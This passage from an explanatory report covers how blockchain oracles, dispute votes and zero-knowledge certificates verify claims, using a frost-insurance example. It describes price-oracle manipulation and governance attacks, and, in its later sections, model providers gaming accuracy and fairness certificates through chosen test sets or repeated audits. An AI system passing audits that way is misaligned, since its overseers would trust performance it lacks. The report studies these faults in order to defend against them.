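or about 0.12%, which is one night in 860. Now suppose all five send their readings through the same company's server, which corrupts them on 2% of nights. The chance of a false majority rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%, which is one night in 47. Adding more stations on the same server can never bring it below 2%.

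These figures describe accidents. A fraudster doesn't pick stations at random, and would attack the server.

A network with many nodes may still have only one source. According to Chainlink's *Data Sources*, most of its prices for cryptocurrencies, ordinary currencies and precious metals come from at least three data companies. But a central bank's interest rate comes directly from that bank, a fund's value comes from its administrator or manager, and the prices of some rarely traded coins come from one data company. If 31 nodes ask one fund administrator for a figure, their agreement can confirm what the administrator published but not whether it was right. Chainlink's *Selecting Quality Data Feeds* says that a single source may be unavoidable when no other exists, and warns that any error in it could harm the programs that rely on it.

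Nodes can share software faults as well as sources. Breidenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover a malformed message that crashes the whole network at once.

*SEMSO* (Xian, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes making each node prove which website it used. The network accepts a result only if the reports behind it come from more than half of the listed websites. The proofs depend on TLS-N, so they need the websites' cooperation. Even with it, the proofs would show only that the nodes visited different websites, and two websites can publish readings from the same thermometer.

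To find out, the verifier has to trace each figure back to an instrument. The insurer's list of five sources might turn out like this:

| Named source | Where it gets the figure | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| National weather service | Its own station | Station 12 |
| Weather app | The weather service | Station 12 |
| Farming news site | The weather app | Station 12 |
| Farmers' association | Its own station | Station 7 |
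| Forecasting company's map | Calculation from nearby stations | Stations 7 and 12 |

The five sources depend on two thermometers, and ice at Station 12 would make most of them wrong. The verifier should also ask who owns each instrument, who made it and which network carries its data. Two sources whose past records show the same gaps or the same odd readings at the same minute probably have a common origin.

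When a company changes its data supplier, the old and new suppliers may be reporting the same measurement. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that since 14 August 2026 the betting site Kalshi has settled its market on New York's daily high temperature with figures from The Weather Company. Before that, it used figures from the National Weather Service. Anyone checking one supplier's figure against the other's would first need to know whether both came from the same thermometer.

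### The Synthetix error of 2019

Synthetix ran a platform on Ethereum where people traded tokens that tracked the prices of currencies and other assets. It combined several commercial price feeds and had a filter to discard outliers. On 25 June 2019, one feed began intermittently reporting a price for the Korean won 1,000 times too high.

The filter should have caught the error. But according to Synthetix, an earlier outage had left only two feeds for the won, and its error reporting hadn't detected the outage. When only two feeds remain and they disagree, a filter can't identify the outlier. The system averaged the two, and the result would have been about 500 times the true rate.

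A trading bot detected the error and traded in and out of the won token. Synthetix put the bot's profit at over $1 billion in less than an hour. The bot could not have collected that much, because its winnings were in another of the platform's own tokens. The Block's *Synthetix suffers oracle attack, more than 37 million synthetic ether exposed* noted that so few people traded this token that its dollar value was hard to calculate. After users alerted it, Synthetix stopped the price feed, which halted all trading. The bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades in exchange for a reward for finding the fault.

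A median would not have helped, because the median of two numbers is their average. With a third working feed, the median would have given the right rate. The system needed a rule against publishing a rate when too few feeds were working, like Chainlink's minimum of 14 replies out of 21. According to samczsun's *So you want to use a price oracle*, outsiders couldn't have spotted the danger because the set of feeds was secret. The insurer should publish the minimum number of stations for a decision and record how many reported each night. If too few reported, it should hold the payment until somebody has investigated.

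### Averaging over time

Comparing sources doesn't help if someone briefly changes what they all measure. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) gives strong evidence that traders did this to Bitcoin's price. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a bet on whether Bitcoin would end a five-minute period at or above its starting price. A Chainlink price drawn from many exchanges settled the bet.

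Someone who held the bet could buy or sell real Bitcoin just before the bet ended and push the price past the starting level. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. When the bet was close to even, about a quarter of the price movement in those seconds reversed in the next ten, so that part of the movement didn't reflect a lasting change in Bitcoin's value.

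Chainlink's medians gave little protection because the exchanges weren't independent. Traders profit from any gap between the exchanges' prices, and their trades quickly close it. The price on Binance typically stayed within about 0.025% of Chainlink's.

Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In some of these periods, market prices implied at least a 90% chance that one side would win with ten seconds left, and the late trading went against that side. In those cases the favorite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. A group of 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The $8.2 million is weaker evidence than it looks because Dai and colleagues selected the accounts by their profits, and some of the owners may have been lucky.

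Better evidence came after 14 August, when Polymarket replaced the price at a single moment with the average over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for a sixth as much. Late pushes against a strong favorite then succeeded 2.5% of the time, close to the 2.0% rate in normal periods. Dai and colleagues also followed 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulated periods in the 79 days before the change. Over 79 days under the new rule, the same accounts made $8,000 from such periods.

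Averaging weakens genuine late changes just as much as false ones. If news moves Bitcoin's price in the last ten seconds, that movement also counts for only a sixth of its size. This matters little for a bet, because both sides know the rule. It matters more for an insurer, because frost damages the blossom whatever the average is. If the air stays at +1 °C for 50 minutes of an hour and falls to −4 °C for the other ten, the hourly average is about +0.2 °C and the frost doesn't appear in the record. The averaging period should therefore be no longer than the shortest cold spell that damages the crop.

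Averaging would also protect the insurer less than it protected Polymarket. Keeping Bitcoin's price up for a whole minute is expensive because other traders sell as it rises, whereas leaving ice around a thermometer for an hour costs nothing. Averaging would work better against a brief burst of heat, like the one somebody apparently applied to the Paris sensor.

### Weighting sources and detecting outliers

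Stations differ in quality, so the insurer might give more weight to those with a good record. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) divides oracle designs into those that use votes, usually backed by deposits, and those that use reputation. Xian and colleagues describe systems that score each data source, and one that uses truth discovery. Truth discovery usually starts with equal weights and calculates a combined value. It then gives more weight to the sources closest to that value, and repeats the calculation with the new weights until they settle.

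A weighted median counts each reading as many times as its weight, which can undo the median's protection against false readings. If the best of five stations has a weight of 5 and the others have 1 each, that station holds five-ninths of the total weight, and forging its reading is enough to set the result. A weighted median is safe only if the false readings hold less than half of the total weight. Capping each station's weight would limit the danger.

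A source's good record may not predict its accuracy when someone would gain from a false reading. A weather station's owner can report accurately for years, when nobody gains from a lie, and then cheat on the one night when 100 claims depend on the reading. Most reliability scores also measure agreement with other sources, because the true value is unknown. Three websites that copy the same thermometer will agree perfectly and earn excellent scores, even if the thermometer is wrong.

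Automatic outlier tests need care when there are few readings. A common test flags any reading more than three standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread) from the mean. In the example with the forged −4.5 °C, the mean is −1.26 °C and the standard deviation is 1.62 °C. The forged reading itself increases the standard deviation, so it is only 2.0 standard deviations from the mean and the test does not flag it. With five readings, none can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

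A test based on medians works much better here. The five readings lie 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 4.0 °C from the median, so the median distance is 0.1 °C and the forged reading is 40 times that far away.

An outlier may be correct. Cold air collects in hollows, so a station at the bottom of a valley can record a real frost that all its neighbors miss. If the insurer automatically discarded that reading, it would wrongly reject claims from farmers there. A fairer test compares each station's difference from its neighbors with its usual difference. Suppose Station 7 is usually about 1 °C colder than its neighbors on clear nights. When they report +1.5 °C, a reading of +0.5 °C is normal for it, but −3.5 °C is not. This test would have flagged the false reading on 21 April.

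Developers often combine these defenses. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) combines time averages, adjustable weights and an automatic pause after extreme changes. In simulations, this reduced the price error from attacks from 55.56% to under 5%. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because a simulated attacker doesn't adapt to the defense as a real one would.

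### Inputs that have only one source

Many AI systems rely on inputs that only one source can supply. Several stations can measure the temperature on a given night, but only the farmer has photographs of the damaged blossom. A hospital's AI system may have only one scan of a patient. A second picture from the same farmer and phone adds little, because someone willing to fake the first could also fake the second. Running three AI models on the same photograph doesn't add sources either.

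The verifier can still compare the photograph with facts that have several sources. Mild readings from the neighboring stations would have contradicted the Station 7 claim, though they couldn't have shown that disease had turned the blossom brown. But on a night of real frost, the same comparison would support every claim in the district, including one from a farmer whose trees were already diseased.

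To check a farmer's claim of frost damage, the insurer needs a second source that the farmer doesn't control, such as a surveyor who visits a random sample of orchards. The surveyor has to visit soon after the frost, because the blossom will have fallen and can't be photographed again when a regulator reviews the file months later. A hospital can repeat a scan, but the patient's condition may have changed, and some scans expose the patient to more radiation.

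## Paying reporters to tell the truth and settling disputes

A surveyor can see damage that no thermometer measures, but may have reasons to misreport it. Suppose 250 farmers in one valley each claim €3,200 for frost damage on the same night, and the insurer says there was no frost. With €800,000 depending on the surveyor's report, either side could afford a large bribe. Blockchain developers have tried to make honesty more profitable than lying. In their designs, several reporters put down deposits, and those who give a false answer are supposed to lose them.

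The program that holds the deposits cannot measure the temperature itself, so most designs compare the reports with one another and take money from reporters who disagree with the majority.

### Why deposits reward agreement

*SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of betting markets on blockchains, traces this method to Truthcoin, a 2014 proposal. Truthcoin's users would vote on the result of each bet, and those who voted against the final result would lose some of their reputation tokens. That year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed SchellingCoin, which would reward reporters whose figures fell in the middle half of those submitted. Augur, a betting platform whose design appeared in 2015, brought a similar vote to Ethereum.

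These systems count tokens instead of people because one person can open any number of accounts. But *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* points out that owners can sell a reputation made of tokens, and that thieves have stolen Augur's reputation tokens. It adds that Truthcoin was still in development in 2025.

Suppose each reporter in the frost dispute deposits €100. Reporters who agree with the majority get the deposit back with a €5 reward, and the others lose it. One reporter has walked through the orchards and knows that there was no frost:

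| What most others report | She reports "no frost" (true) | She reports "frost" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| No frost | Gains €5 | Loses €100 |
| Frost | Loses €100 | Gains €5 |

If she thinks the others will say "no frost" with probability p, telling the truth earns her 5p − 100(1 − p) on average, and lying earns her 5(1 − p) − 100p. The truth pays better only if p is above one half. What she saw in the orchards affects the calculation only as a clue to what the others will say. Raising the deposit to €10,000 would leave the cutoff at one half and only give her a stronger reason to follow the majority she expects.

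Economists compare this to a beauty contest that John Maynard Keynes described, in which people win by choosing the faces that most others choose. Rahman and colleagues explain that such votes often work because the truth is a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking to each other because they expect everyone else to choose it. For example, if the question is who won a football match, a voter's best guess about how strangers will vote is the team that actually won.

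The obvious answer to the frost claim might be false. Every reporter can look up the signed reading of −3.5 °C from Station 7, but few will have visited the orchards. Even a reporter who knows there was no frost might vote for frost to protect her deposit, because she expects the others to copy the station's reading.

### How much money has to be at stake

Economic security requires that corrupting a report costs the attacker at least as much as it could bring in. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, turn this into a rule for votes in which each reporter's weight is proportional to the deposit:

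total deposits ≥ possible gain ÷ share of the vote needed to win

If a result needs 65% of the vote, the €800,000 frost dispute requires deposits of €800,000 ÷ 0.65, or about €1.23 million. Anyone who controls 65% of that money has €800,000 to lose. If a simple majority were enough, the deposits would have to total €1.6 million. The higher threshold requires smaller deposits, but it lets anyone with more than 35% of the vote block a true result.

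Several things can raise the required amount:

| Situation | Deposits needed at a 65% threshold |
|---|---|
| One dispute over €800,000 | €1.23 million |
| The same deposits also back an €800,000 dispute in the next valley | €2.46 million |
| Attackers lose their deposits only 80% of the time | €1.54 million |
| Attackers also stand to win €400,000 in a side bet on frost | €1.85 million |

In the second case, reporters could cheat in both valleys and lose their deposits only once. The last case is hard to guard against because the side bet may be secret.

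The rule also assumes that successful attackers lose their deposits, which is false if the majority vote determines what counts as true. A group with 65% of the vote can declare that there was frost, keep its deposits, and collect penalties from the honest minority.

These systems rely on an indirect penalty. Voters have to hold the system's own token, and its price should fall if people stop trusting the results. Liu and colleagues object that this loss isn't tied to what attackers gain from a particular vote and doesn't compensate the victims. Rahman and colleagues add that a lower token price makes the next attack cheaper.

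### UMA's optimistic oracle

UMA, a company-backed protocol with its own token, provides the most heavily used voting system of this kind. It settles many of Polymarket's bets with an optimistic oracle, which, like EigenAI, accepts an answer unless somebody objects. The procedure works like this:

1. Polymarket submits a question, with rules for answering it.
2. A proposer submits an answer and a bond, usually $750.
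3. Other people have a fixed period, between two hours and two days, to dispute the answer. If nobody does, it becomes final.
4. Anyone who disputes it has to post an equal bond. On Polymarket, the first dispute usually restarts the question, and somebody proposes an answer again.
5. If somebody disputes the new answer too, people who have deposited UMA tokens vote. They first publish commitments to their votes and reveal the votes later, so that nobody can simply copy the others. An answer needs 65% to win.
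6. Voters on the losing side lose part of their deposits.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, says a vote takes 48 to 96 hours. OpenZeppelin, a security company that audited a newer link between UMA and Polymarket in 2026, describes much the same sequence, except that an approved party must trigger the final settlement.

An insurer could settle undisputed claims at almost no cost, because reporters would have to investigate only the few that somebody contested.

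### How often people dispute the answers

Published dispute rates for UMA range from 0.2% to 2%. UMA reported a rate of 2% of all answers in *Recent Improvements to UMA's Optimistic Oracle* (May 2025) and about 1.3% three months later in *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers*. Kota uses 1.5%.

Two studies counted the disputes in blockchain records. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, covers Polymarket up to 30 November 2025. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, continue to the end of August 2026. Subtracting the first count from the second gives a rough figure for the months in between:

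| Period | Proposed answers | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 November 2025 | 159,447 | 1,604 | 1.0% |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | 1,964,017 | 2,730 | 0.14% |
| Whole period | 2,123,464 | 4,334 | 0.20% |

The middle row is approximate because the two studies may not cover the same contracts, but it still accounts for most of the disagreement. The number of proposals grew more than twelvefold in nine months, so recent markets dominate the later average. Disputes became more frequent over that period but made up a smaller share of proposals.

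The rate also varies with the version of Polymarket's software that handled the question. Nechepurenko found that people disputed 2.6% of proposals under one older version and 0.26% under the newest. When the newest version came into use in August 2025, UMA also introduced a list of approved proposers, which may have prevented some bad proposals. The mix of questions may have changed as well, and Nechepurenko doesn't attribute the fall to the list.

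Most disputes are about timing rather than the facts. UMA said in May 2025 that timing accounted for over 80% of them, usually because somebody had proposed an answer too early. In UMA's records of 3,323 challenged cases, Liu and colleagues found that 54% ended with the ruling "too early", 25% with "yes", 19% with "no" and the rest with "unknown".

UMA calculated that only about 0.4% of answers face a dispute about their accuracy, a fifth of the 2% that are disputed for any reason. It then concluded that voters agree on 99.6% of the requests that reach a vote. That doesn't follow, because the undisputed 98% never reach a vote.

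A low dispute rate doesn't establish a low error rate either, since nobody may have checked the undisputed answers. Polymarket's losing bettors have a reason to check, but a farmer who receives too much has no reason to complain.

### The Ukraine mineral deal vote

In March 2025, Polymarket offered a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. People traded about $7 million of shares in it. According to Liu and colleagues, someone proposed "yes" although Ukraine hadn't yet reached a deal that met the rules. Someone else challenged the proposal, but UMA's process still ended with "yes".

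Polymarket called the vote an "unprecedented" governance attack by a large holder of UMA tokens, according to a headline in The Block. The evidence against "yes" was public, so better information alone wouldn't have prevented the result. The $7 million in trading volume doesn't measure the attacker's gain, because it counts the same share every time somebody sells it.

Rahman and colleagues cite this market as an example of how a large holder can intimidate other voters. A smaller holder who sees a large one back a false answer may expect that answer to win and vote for it to avoid a penalty. Hidden ballots make this harder, but they don't stop a large holder from announcing its vote in advance.

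The later list of approved proposers might have stopped the premature "yes" from being proposed. But it wouldn't stop people who held enough tokens from approving a false answer once a question reached a vote.

### Who holds the votes

Rahman and colleagues reported in October 2025 that five wallets (blockchain accounts) controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%. If those 13 agreed, they could decide any question. The largest five couldn't win alone, but they could block any answer, because everyone else held only 54.4%, which wasn't enough to decide a question.

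More recent evidence gives no sign that voting power has spread out. According to The Defiant (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation published in May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. This can't be compared directly with the earlier figures, which cover five and 13 wallets, but here too a small group could dominate the vote. One person may own several wallets, so the true concentration could be higher.

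The Journal also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. Chepkova (2026) reports the same findings in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

In the frost dispute, few people would accept a panel on which some of the farmers, or the insurer's shareholders, could vote on their own claims without disclosing their interest. Having an interest in the result doesn't prove that somebody voted dishonestly, and a person who has bet on an event may know more about it than most.

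### Voting first and punishing false votes later

Liu and colleagues propose a way to take deposits from a dishonest majority. Their design adds a trusted reviewer who can examine a vote after it ends:

1. Somebody proposes an answer, and it becomes final if nobody challenges it.
2. If somebody does, the system estimates how much anyone could gain from a false result. It then announces a reward for voters, who choose how much of their own money to put at risk.
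3. The vote goes ahead only if the deposits satisfy the economic security rule.
4. The winning answer triggers the payout immediately, but the deposits behind it stay locked for a while.
5. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, those who supported the false answer lose their deposits, and the money goes to the people they harmed.

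The reviewer doesn't reverse the payout. If voters falsely declared a frost, the farmers would keep their €800,000 and the insurer would receive compensation from the forfeited deposits, so the size of those deposits matters a lot.

Liu and colleagues prove that no group of voters can profit from a false result in any vote their system allows. When several votes share deposits, the system also limits how much each voter has to cover in total. For example, a voter with €1 million could provide €600,000 of the required security for either of two disputes, but not for both.

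The proof assumes that every question has one correct answer and that voters who take part find out what it is. It also assumes that somebody appeals every false result in time and that the reviewer always punishes the right people. The guarantee would not hold if attackers could escape punishment or if the system underestimated their gain.

A second proof shows how to set rewards that make taking part worthwhile for enough of the voters who would rather not spend time checking evidence. Liu and colleagues simulated these rewards for disputed Polymarket markets, using UMA's real distribution of tokens. Assuming an average checking cost of $0.20 with help from AI, the total reward was at most about $20 for 99% of the markets that could go ahead. That figure rose to about $120 if checking cost $1, for about five minutes of human work, and to about $480 if it cost $4, for about 20 minutes.

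Even the highest of these is less than UMA's usual $750 bond, so one forfeited bond could pay for a vote. But the rewards are low partly because one or a few wealthy voters can often supply all the deposits a market needs. The design makes it costly for such voters to lie, but doesn't reduce their power. Checking for frost would also cost more than checking a news story. Five reporters charging €200 each to visit the valley would cost €1,000, still little compared with €800,000.

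The simulation also revealed a weakness in UMA. In 24 markets, the required deposits were larger than all the money UMA's voters had staked. Liu and colleagues suggest sending such markets straight to the reviewer.

The design therefore brings back the trusted party that deposits were meant to replace. The reviewer handles only appeals and the largest disputes, which costs much less than having an official decide everything. But an attacker who can bribe or deceive the reviewer can escape the penalty. The insurer and the farmers would have to agree on the reviewer in advance, as parties to a contract often agree on an arbitrator.

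### Language models as judges

A language model can read the rules and the evidence in seconds, and nobody needs to pay it a reward. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that UMA had already settled. Each model answered every question three times, and its most common answer counted.

Kota tested three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, whose own staff decide the results. All three received the same search results. In one test they answered separately and then voted, with more weight for confident answers. In another they read each other's reasoning and could change their answers.

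| Judge | Questions | Agreement with the official result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same 259 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | The same 259 | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek V3, the best single model in Kota's test | 1,189 Kalshi questions | 82.4% |
| Three models, weighted vote | The same 1,189 | 83.4% |
| Three models after a debate | The same 1,189 | About 76% |

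The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. The Polymarket figures measure agreement with UMA, which isn't always right. This method would have counted a correct "no" on the mineral deal question as an error. Wen and colleagues relied on instructions to keep the models from using information published after UMA's decision. If a model found the ruling online anyway, its score would be too high.

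Adding more models helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 identical errors. Kota attributes the debate's poor results to confident but wrong answers that led other models to abandon correct ones.

The models were much more reliable when all three agreed with high confidence. This happened for 47% of the questions, and their shared answer was right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes settling those cases automatically and sending the rest to people. In this test, about 12 of the 560 automatic decisions would have been wrong, and people would have had to decide about 630 cases.

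An insurer could use models in this way to sort disputes, but one forged temperature could still mislead all three.

### Can money solve the oracle problem?

People who design these systems argue that a blockchain doesn't need certainty about the outside world, which banks and courts don't have either. They think it is enough for a lie to cost more than it can earn, and Liu and colleagues have proved that a voting system can meet this condition. If a false frost report earns €800,000 but costs the people who make it €900,000, rational people won't make one.

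Caldarelli disagrees in *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, where he treats the problem as one of knowledge, which technology can reduce but not eliminate. Deposits change what people can gain from lying, but someone still has to determine who lied.

The proof by Liu and colleagues supports Caldarelli on this point, because it shows how to motivate honesty but assumes a reviewer who can identify the correct answer. Sometimes no reviewer can. Rahman and colleagues mention a bet on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility. The two countries gave different accounts, and no neutral party could visit the site.

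Other disputes are about what words mean. Polymarket's customers traded more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket with matching trousers, and UMA's voters decided that this wasn't a suit. In 2026 they had to decide whether a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy counted if it happened before the deadline but became public afterward. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee, because it makes no sense to punish people for wrong answers when no correct answer exists.

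Caldarelli accepts that a partial solution can be good enough. His example is degree certificates that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology signs and records on a blockchain. The blockchain can't confirm that a student passed the exams, but the university has little reason to certify false degrees. Deposits can also be good enough if a trustworthy person can find out the truth later at a reasonable cost. They can improve the evidence too, because a reporter with €10,000 at risk has a reason to check a second weather station, at least if she expects other reporters to do the same.

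### AI claims that later evidence can settle

Deposits are therefore most useful for claims about AI systems that somebody can check against a later event. The insurer, or the company that supplied its model, could deposit money that it would lose if the claim about the system proved false.

| Claim | Later evidence | Could a deposit help? |
|---|---|---|
| There was frost in the valley on 21 April | Other stations, or a visit within a few days | Yes, if somebody collects the evidence in time |
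| M's damage estimates are accurate on average | The autumn harvest | Partly, because hail and drought also reduce harvests |
| M made every decision | A proof or rerun that contradicts a record | Yes, for exceptions that come to light |
| A hospital's model misses fewer than 5% of tumors | Later diagnoses | Yes, but it could take years |
| A bank's model rejected only people who wouldn't have repaid a loan | None, because they never received one | No |
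| A hiring model treats applicants fairly | None until everyone agrees on a measure of fairness | Not yet |

As with EigenAI, the deposit required depends on how likely cheating is to be exposed. Suppose there was frost, and the insurer could save €800,000 by using a false reading to reject all 250 claims. If somebody exposed this, the insurer would have to pay the farmers and lose its deposit. If the chance of exposure is p, cheating yields no average profit only if the deposit is at least €800,000 × (1 − p) ÷ p.

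| Chance of exposure | Smallest sufficient deposit |
|---|---|
| 50% | €800,000 |
| 10% | €7.2 million |
| 1% | €79.2 million |

Better evidence is usually cheaper than a larger deposit. If a second weather station raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 50%, the insurer could deposit €6.4 million less. No deposit would be large enough in the case of the bank's rejected applicants, because the chance of exposure is zero.

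## Testing the model on cases its provider did not choose

The autumn harvest gives some idea of how accurate M's damage estimates were, but by then the insurer has paid the farmers. A regulator may want evidence before the season starts. Suppose the insurer claims that M is 90% accurate, meaning that 90% of its estimates fall within 10 percentage points of the true damage. Other companies make similar claims, such as a bank's claim that its model approves loans for men and women at the same rate.

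The regulator could test M directly if it had a copy. If the insurer wants to keep M secret, it can use a zero-knowledge proof to show how well M did on a test without revealing the weights.

### How a certificate of accuracy works

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. An auditor collects test cases and gives them to the insurer. Each case has photographs, a temperature and the correct damage figure.
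2. The insurer commits to M's weights.
3. The insurer runs M on every case and proves that the committed model got at least 90% of them right.
4. The auditor checks the proof and certifies the commitment.
5. During the season, the insurer attaches a proof to each decision, showing that it came from the certified model.

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call the third step verifiable testing in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*. This step stops the insurer from inflating the score, and the fifth step stops the insurer from using a worse model after the test. Attestable Audits uses secure hardware for the same purposes.

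The weakness is the order of the first two steps. If the insurer sees the cases before it commits to a model, it can choose one that does well on those cases and badly on others. The proof would still be valid, because the model did get the test cases right, but the test set would be a false input, like the −3.5 °C from Station 7.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., July 2026) showed that a model could earn a certificate for over 99% accuracy and still score under 30% on new cases of the same kind. The paper's main example is also an insurer, one that saves money by wrongly denying claims.

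They then reviewed nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy:

| Verdict | Schemes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 3 | The provider chooses the data that the certificate depends on |
| Vulnerable if the test data is public | 3 | The papers don't say when the provider sees the test cases, and they suggest using public ones |
| Resistant | 3 | The provider commits to the model before it sees the test cases, or the checks use customers' real requests |

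Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is sound. The proofs establish what a model did on one set of cases, but an auditor wants to know how it will do on the next. Even the three resistant schemes give no formal guarantee about unchecked cases.

### Committing first and drawing the cases afterwards

Luck and colleagues propose a definition of a secure certificate that covers future cases. It has four requirements:

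- **Completeness:** A model that has the claimed property passes, except with a small probability.
- **Binding:** The provider can't change the model or its training data after committing to them.
- **Zero knowledge:** The audit reveals nothing about the model except that it has the property.
- **Relaxed knowledge soundness:** A model that clearly lacks the property fails with high probability, even if the provider cheats.

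The last requirement is new. It is "relaxed" because no finite test can reliably distinguish a model that is 90% accurate from one that is 89.9%.

Their remedy, which they call commit-sample-prove, changes the order of the steps. The insurer first commits to M. The auditor then draws fresh cases at random and reveals them, by which time the insurer can no longer adapt M to the test. Finally, the insurer proves how the committed model performed on those cases. Luck and colleagues prove that this procedure meets their definition if the commitment and the proof system are secure and there are enough cases. Several of the schemes they reviewed would need little more than this change of order.

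For fresh cases, the auditor could use claims from other insurers, use photographs and damage figures that the farmers' association had collected and kept secret, or wait for the first frosts of the season. Last year's claims wouldn't be suitable, because the insurer has the files and may have trained M on them. The cases have to resemble the claims that M will handle, since a test on apple orchards is weak evidence of M's accuracy on vineyards.

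The insurer also needs protection from an auditor who picks unusually hard cases. The two could agree on a numbered pool of cases that the insurer hasn't seen, with the auditor committing to its contents. After the insurer has committed to M, they could use the numbers from a public lottery draw to select the test cases.

### How many cases the auditor needs

Even with random cases, M's score could be too high or too low by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often this happens. If n is the number of cases and δ is the allowed error, then

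P(measured accuracy is off by δ or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

For an error of 3 percentage points and 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.03²) ≈ 2,050

Luck and colleagues set the pass mark slightly below the claimed accuracy so that an honest provider rarely fails by chance. With 2,050 cases and a claim of 90%, the pass mark would be 87%. A model that is 90% accurate would then pass at least 95% of the time, and one that is less than 84% accurate would pass at most 5% of the time. The certificate is therefore evidence that the model is at least 84% accurate. A regulator who wants the same assurance for 90% accuracy would have to set the pass mark at 93%.

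Testing for fairness takes more cases. A common measure, demographic parity, compares how often the model decides in favor of each group. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether M approves claims from small and large orchards at the same rate. Chance can affect both measured rates, so each has to be accurate to within 1.5 percentage points for the difference between them to be accurate to within 3.

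| Allowed error | Cases for accuracy | Cases per group for demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | About 740 | About 3,510 |
| 3 points | About 2,050 | About 9,740 |
| 2 points | About 4,610 | About 21,910 |
| 1 point | About 18,450 | About 87,640 |

The regulator would need about 19,500 cases for the fairness test, nearly twice as many as the insurer handles in a season. But it wouldn't need correct damage figures for these cases, because demographic parity depends only on M's decisions and the size of each orchard.

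In the accuracy test, the correct figures would probably cost far more than the proofs. If a surveyor charges €200 per orchard, 2,050 visits would cost €410,000, while proofs at Sable's price of 6.4 cents each would cost about $130. The auditor could save money by using a less cautious formula than Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any model. If M is about 90% accurate, the usual approximation from opinion polling gives an error of 3 points with only about 385 cases, which would reduce the surveying bill to €77,000.

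Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. If all 2,050 came from one valley on one night, they would share a frost, a weather station and perhaps a disease. M could do well on all of them and fail in another valley.

### Why the auditor can't reuse the cases

The insurer has to see the cases to produce its proof, so they are no longer fresh afterwards. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model fixed before the cases were drawn. If the insurer trains a new version of M after seeing these cases, that version may do better on them than on others.

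This can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose the insurer tries 100 new versions on the old cases and submits the best one. Each version's score has up to a 5% chance of being wrong by 3 points or more, so a few of the 100 could easily have misleading scores, and the insurer is likely to pick one whose score is high by chance. Replacing only some of the cases isn't safe, because Luck and colleagues found that a provider could mislead an audit even if it knew only a small fraction of the test set.

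They suggest three alternatives:

- The auditor can collect new cases for every audit, which is simple but expensive.
- The auditor and the provider can calculate the score through a joint computation like the one in DECO, so that the provider never sees the cases. This requires more cryptography.
- The auditor can keep checking the provider's real decisions while customers use the system.

Fresh cases don't fully protect the auditor if the insurer can repeat the audit until its model passes. A model that is less than 84% accurate has up to a 5% chance of passing each audit. Over 20 audits, its chance of passing at least once could be as high as 64%, even with new cases every time. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish the failures along with the certificate.

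### Checking real claims during the season

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use customers' real requests to check fairness. For the insurer, their system would work like this:

1. The insurer commits to M and proves that M treats the two groups alike on a set of cases that the insurer may choose itself.
2. When a farmer submits a claim, the farmer and the insurer sign what they send each other. The farmer's app then sends the auditor a hash of the claim and the decision.
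3. After the season, the insurer commits to its records of all the claims and proves that the difference between the groups' approval rates is below an agreed limit.
4. The auditor draws a random sample from each group. For each claim in the sample, the insurer proves that M made the decision and that the record matches the farmer's hash.

The insurer could still choose misleading cases in step 1, but it would gain little by doing so, because the later steps measure what happened to real farmers. The auditor never sees the claims or the model.

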